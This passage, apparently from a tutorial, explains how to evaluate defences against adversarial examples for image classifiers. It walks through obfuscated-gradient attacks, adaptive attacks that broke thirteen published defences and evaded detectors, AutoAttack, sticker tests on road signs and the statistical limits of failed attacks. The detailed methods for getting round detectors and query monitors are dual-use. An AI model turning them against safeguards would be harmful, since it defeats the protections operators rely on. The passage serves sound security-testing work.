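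- Steps without a usable gradient, such as rounding: the attacker runs the real defence, but replaces the step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.
- Randomness: the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, as Lin and colleagues did when they tested purification.
- Very long calculations, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control: the attacker searches over a different variable that avoids the long calculation.

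One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most small changes in colour leave the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Combined with adversarial training, the defence reportedly kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each value by about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues replaced the sudden steps with ramps when calculating the gradient, and their attack cut accuracy to 30%.

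Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50% accuracy, so the encoding had made the model easier to attack. Its designers had trained the model against an attack that was too weak to find its real errors. Their own results suggested this, because images prepared on a different model had reduced accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack had reduced it only to 80%.

The two defences that performed as claimed were both forms of adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation budget of about 8/255, and the other kept 15% at half that budget.

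### Thirteen defences tested with adaptive attacks

Researchers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. They chose defences that covered different ideas, so the result does not show how many defences fail in general. But they reported every defence they chose, and the designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, while those of the thirteenth did not reply.

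Five of the thirteen defences show how the original tests went wrong. The perturbation budget was about 8/255 for all of them except Ensemble Diversity, where it was 0.01.

| Defence | Fault in the original test | Reported result | Result under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All keeps only the strongest signals in each layer | Attacks followed gradients that the defence breaks on purpose | 50.0% accuracy, with adversarial training | 0.16% |
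| Ensemble Diversity trains several models to differ from one another | Attacks stopped after too few steps | 48.4% accuracy | 0% |
| Error Correcting Codes combines models trained on different yes-or-no questions | Unstable arithmetic spoiled the gradient | 57% accuracy | Under 5% |
| The Odds are Odd rejects images whose scores change too much under noise | Attacks aimed only for a wrong answer, so they left unusual scores | 71.4% of attacks detected | None detected |
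| Mixup Inference blends each input with other images | Testers averaged several failed attacks instead of averaging the gradient | About 57% accuracy | 43.9%, compared with 42.5% without the defence |

Defeating Ensemble Diversity mostly required running attacks for longer and repeating them. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps instead of ten cut it to 10%. Three repetitions from random starting points brought it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves back towards the original, brought it to 5%, and repeating that attack brought it to zero. The original test had used many attacks, but three were nearly identical and so failed for the same reason.

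The attack on The Odds are Odd matters more for layered systems, which often combine a classifier with a detector. PGD tends to produce wrong answers with abnormally high confidence, and the Carlini-Wagner attack produces images abnormally close to the decision boundary. A detector can learn to recognise both patterns. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, which left little for any check based on those scores to detect.

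In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences against adversarial examples by making better use of existing techniques. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and they concluded that people have to design adaptive attacks for each defence by hand. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues reported a similar pattern in defences of language models, most of which failed against stronger adaptive attacks.

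### Signs that a test has gone wrong

Some results are impossible if an attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues listed several, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, added further checks:

- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack must be faulty.
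- A single-step attack beats one that takes many steps, or random noise finds errors that the gradient-based attack misses.
- Success does not rise with a larger budget. Every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails. The attacker could simply replace the stop sign with a picture of a speed limit sign.
- Doubling the number of steps still raises the success rate, which means that the attack stopped too early.

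Error Correcting Codes showed the fourth of these warning signs. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Yet the paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at that budget, and treated the same graph as evidence that the defence did not mask the gradient.

A test that shows none of these signs can still be wrong. The published evaluation of The Odds are Odd, for example, showed no clear signs, partly because it reported so few figures.

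### AutoAttack and larger sets of attacks

Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to make basic testing more reliable. It runs four attacks in sequence without asking the user to choose any settings:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses cross-entropy as its loss.
2. The same method with a loss based on ratios between the model's scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not affect this loss, which defeats one simple way of masking gradients.
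3. Fast Adaptive Boundary, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
4. Square, which tries random square-shaped changes and uses only the model's scores, so masked gradients do not stop it.

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, uses AutoAttack. A model that does badly is less robust than its designers claimed, but one that does well has only survived four attacks that Croce and Hein fixed before anyone designed the defence. AutoAttack is not tailored to bypass a particular detector or query monitor, and its usual limits on changes to the input do not cover sticker attacks. It is therefore a reasonable minimum test for the company's model, but it cannot replace an adaptive attack.

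Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, a paper from July 2026, criticise the use of a single budget. They use minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the model on each image. If *d*(*x*) is the smallest change found for image *x*, then accuracy at any budget ε is

ρ(ε) = share of images with *d*(*x*) > ε,

where *d*(*x*) is zero for images that the model already gets wrong. One set of attacks thus gives the whole curve. The choice of budget turned out to matter a great deal. When they ran AutoAttack at ten budgets, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking under ℓ₂. A company that chose its model from a ranking at one budget might have chosen differently at another.

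They also built larger sets of attacks, repeatedly giving more computation to whichever attack improved the average result most per unit of computation. They used 17 defended models to choose the attacks and 13 others to test the choice. With 12,000 passes through the model per image, the new sets matched or beat AutoAttack in 28 of 39 comparisons at AutoAttack's own budgets: all 13 models under ℓ₂, ten under ℓ₁ and five under ℓ∞. Under ℓ₂, one ImageNet model's accuracy was 20.3% against AutoAttack and 15.5% against the new set.

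The improvement is useful but uneven, and AutoAttack remained slightly stronger on average under ℓ∞, the most common budget. The new attacks also all need gradients, so they are a poor test of a defence that masks gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding black-box and patch attacks. Until someone adds these, the company would also need to run AutoAttack.

A curve can also shorten testing. Further computation can only lower the curve, so if a new defence already does worse after 4,000 passes than the old one does after 12,000, the company can reject the new one without finishing the test.

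### A procedure for the road-sign service

Suppose the company protects its upload service with a query monitor and double masking. It claims that nobody working through customer accounts can develop a small sticker that makes the service read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A test of this claim has seven parts:

1. Fix the threat model before testing. The attacker knows how both layers work, can open 1,000 accounts and send 100,000 queries about each sign, and may use one square sticker covering up to 2% of the image. The company can limit queries but not the attacker's own computing. It may keep a random value in the monitor secret, but Carlini and colleagues would accept this only if the company can easily replace the value and attackers cannot work it out from the answers.
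2. State the shared step behind each layer. The monitor relies on attackers sending many related queries about one sign, and the masks rely on the sticker staying within one small area.
3. Attack each layer separately. Testers switch off the monitor and attack the masked model with full knowledge of it, then switch off the masks and try to evade the monitor. They also attack the model with both layers off. If an attack fails even there, its failure against a defence means nothing.
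4. Attack the whole system. Separate tests do not reveal correlated failure, so testers need an attack aimed at both layers at once. They should report union accuracy, which counts a sign as lost if any of their attacks succeeds on it.
5. Withhold whole families of attacks from the developers until the defence is finished.
6. Measure the burden on honest customers, including accuracy on unaltered photographs, false alarms and delay. If the system can reject uploads, testers should report the results for a range of thresholds. They should also measure delay during an attack, when double masking needs its second round.
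7. Publish the model, code, thresholds, attack settings and failed attempts. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding other people's defences as they did testing them, according to Carlini and colleagues. Outsiders can rerun standard attacks with tools such as Armory and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, but the company has to supply its adaptive attacks.

Testers should not follow such a list mechanically. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass every item on their own much longer checklist.

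### Withholding a family of attacks

If the monitor really acts on a shared step, it should stop attacks that its developers have never seen, provided those attacks use the step. Suppose the developers tune it against NES and Square, which use the model's scores. Testers hold back HopSkipJump, QEBA and the Boundary Attack, which use only labels and follow the decision boundary. The results might look like this:

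| Attack | Seen by the developers? | Share of attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| NES and Square | Yes | 97% |
| A new variant of NES | No, but they saw others from its family | 95% |
| HopSkipJump, QEBA and Boundary | No, nor any others from their family | 58% |

The 58% figure shows that the monitor has mostly learned the habits of score-based attacks, although the 95% figure alone would suggest that it generalises well. The company could therefore claim a defence against that family of attacks, but not against probing with related queries. The same reasoning applies to altered images, where MultiRobustBench found very large gaps between average and worst-case results across many kinds of attack.

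Withholding some attacks from a defence's developers is not enough if those attacks are not designed to get past the defence. Blacklight stopped all six standard attacks on every set of images until Feng and colleagues adapted them. If its developers had seen only three of the attacks, it would still have scored perfectly on the other three. Testers therefore have to adapt the withheld attacks to the finished defence, which is much more work than running existing code.

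Testers should also try to avoid the shared step, for example by using a substitute model to prepare a sticker. They can then estimate *c′*, the difficulty of the easiest way round the defence, from how much time and money that route takes and how often it succeeds.

A separate team should keep the withheld attacks and use them once. If the developers change the monitor after seeing the results, those attacks have become part of development, and the next test needs a different family of attacks. The company will soon run out of published families, which is one reason to hire people who can invent new ones.

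### Testing with printed stickers

The tests so far could all use altered image files, but the company's claim is about stickers on real signs. Dela Cruz and colleagues report that physical attacks depend heavily on the distance and the camera, and that many apparent improvements in defences disappear when the camera, the scale or the object carrying the pattern changes.

The company could print 20 stickers and photograph each on a stop sign in every combination of five distances, three angles, four kinds of light and three cameras, which gives 180 photographs per sticker and 3,600 in all. The company also needs 180 photographs of the sign without a sticker, so that testers do not blame a sticker when glare alone has made the sign unreadable. At least one camera should be a model the developers did not use, since cameras sharpen, compress and remove noise in different ways.

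Testers should design the stickers to work across this range by averaging the gradient over simulated distances, angles and lighting. A sticker designed for a single view will probably fail in most others, which will make the defence look better than it is.

Distance also affects whether the attack stays within the threat model. A sticker that covers 2% of a photograph taken from 10 metres covers about 8% from 5 metres, because halving the distance doubles its apparent width and height. Masks planned for 2% then no longer provide any guarantee. Cropping each photograph to the sign would keep the sticker's share roughly constant, but attackers could then target the cropping software too.

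### What 300 failed attacks can show

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has probability *p* of success, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

If *n* independent attack attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate per attempt is about 3/*n*. Even a low rate can let an attacker succeed eventually, because the attacker can keep trying.

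The attempts also have to be independent. The 3,600 photographs in the physical test show only 20 stickers, and photographs of the same sticker tend to give similar results. If no sticker works in any photograph, the upper bound on the share of such stickers that would work somewhere in the test is about 14%, not the 0.1% that 3,600 independent attempts would give. Withheld families give an even weaker bound. If three families all fail, the bound on the share of possible families that would succeed is 63%, assuming the three were a random sample.

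The larger problem is that the bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test, and an attacker who adapts does not draw at random. In the original test of Ensemble Diversity, 48.4% of images withstood the attacks, but under better attacks none did. With 10,000 test images, the statistical margin of error on the original figure would be about one percentage point. Testing more images would have reduced that margin without correcting the estimate.

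Random trials are also a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

The calculation is more trustworthy for honest uploads, because nobody is adapting to the defence. Even so, 3,000 varied uploads without a false alarm show only that the false-alarm rate is probably below 0.1%, which could still be too high for a busy service.

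### How a certificate differs from a test

An attack can only show that a model is at least as weak as the attack found it to be. A certificate works from the other side, so that for a given set of test images and a given threat model,

certified accuracy ≤ true accuracy under the worst attack ≤ accuracy under the best attack found.

In the earlier road-sign experiments with mask-aware training, PatchCleanser certified 53.5% of images with one network, and the network classified 80.9% correctly under actual patches. If those patches stayed within the certified size, the network's true worst-case accuracy against patches of that size lies between the two figures. Better attacks could lower the 80.9%, and better proofs could raise the 53.5%. The 80.9% is probably too high, because testers had prepared the patches against the undefended network.

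Carlini and colleagues point out that certificates usually cover a particular set of examples and guarantee nothing about other inputs. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the Shadow Attack, by Ghiasi and colleagues, as a way to break certified defences. The attack makes natural-looking changes that exceed the certified limit, and it can make the system certify a wrong answer. The proof remains correct, but a customer who takes the certificate as a sign that the image is genuine will be misled.

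The company should still attack the images it has certified. If an attack within the stated limits succeeds on one of them, the proof or the software that applies it contains a mistake.
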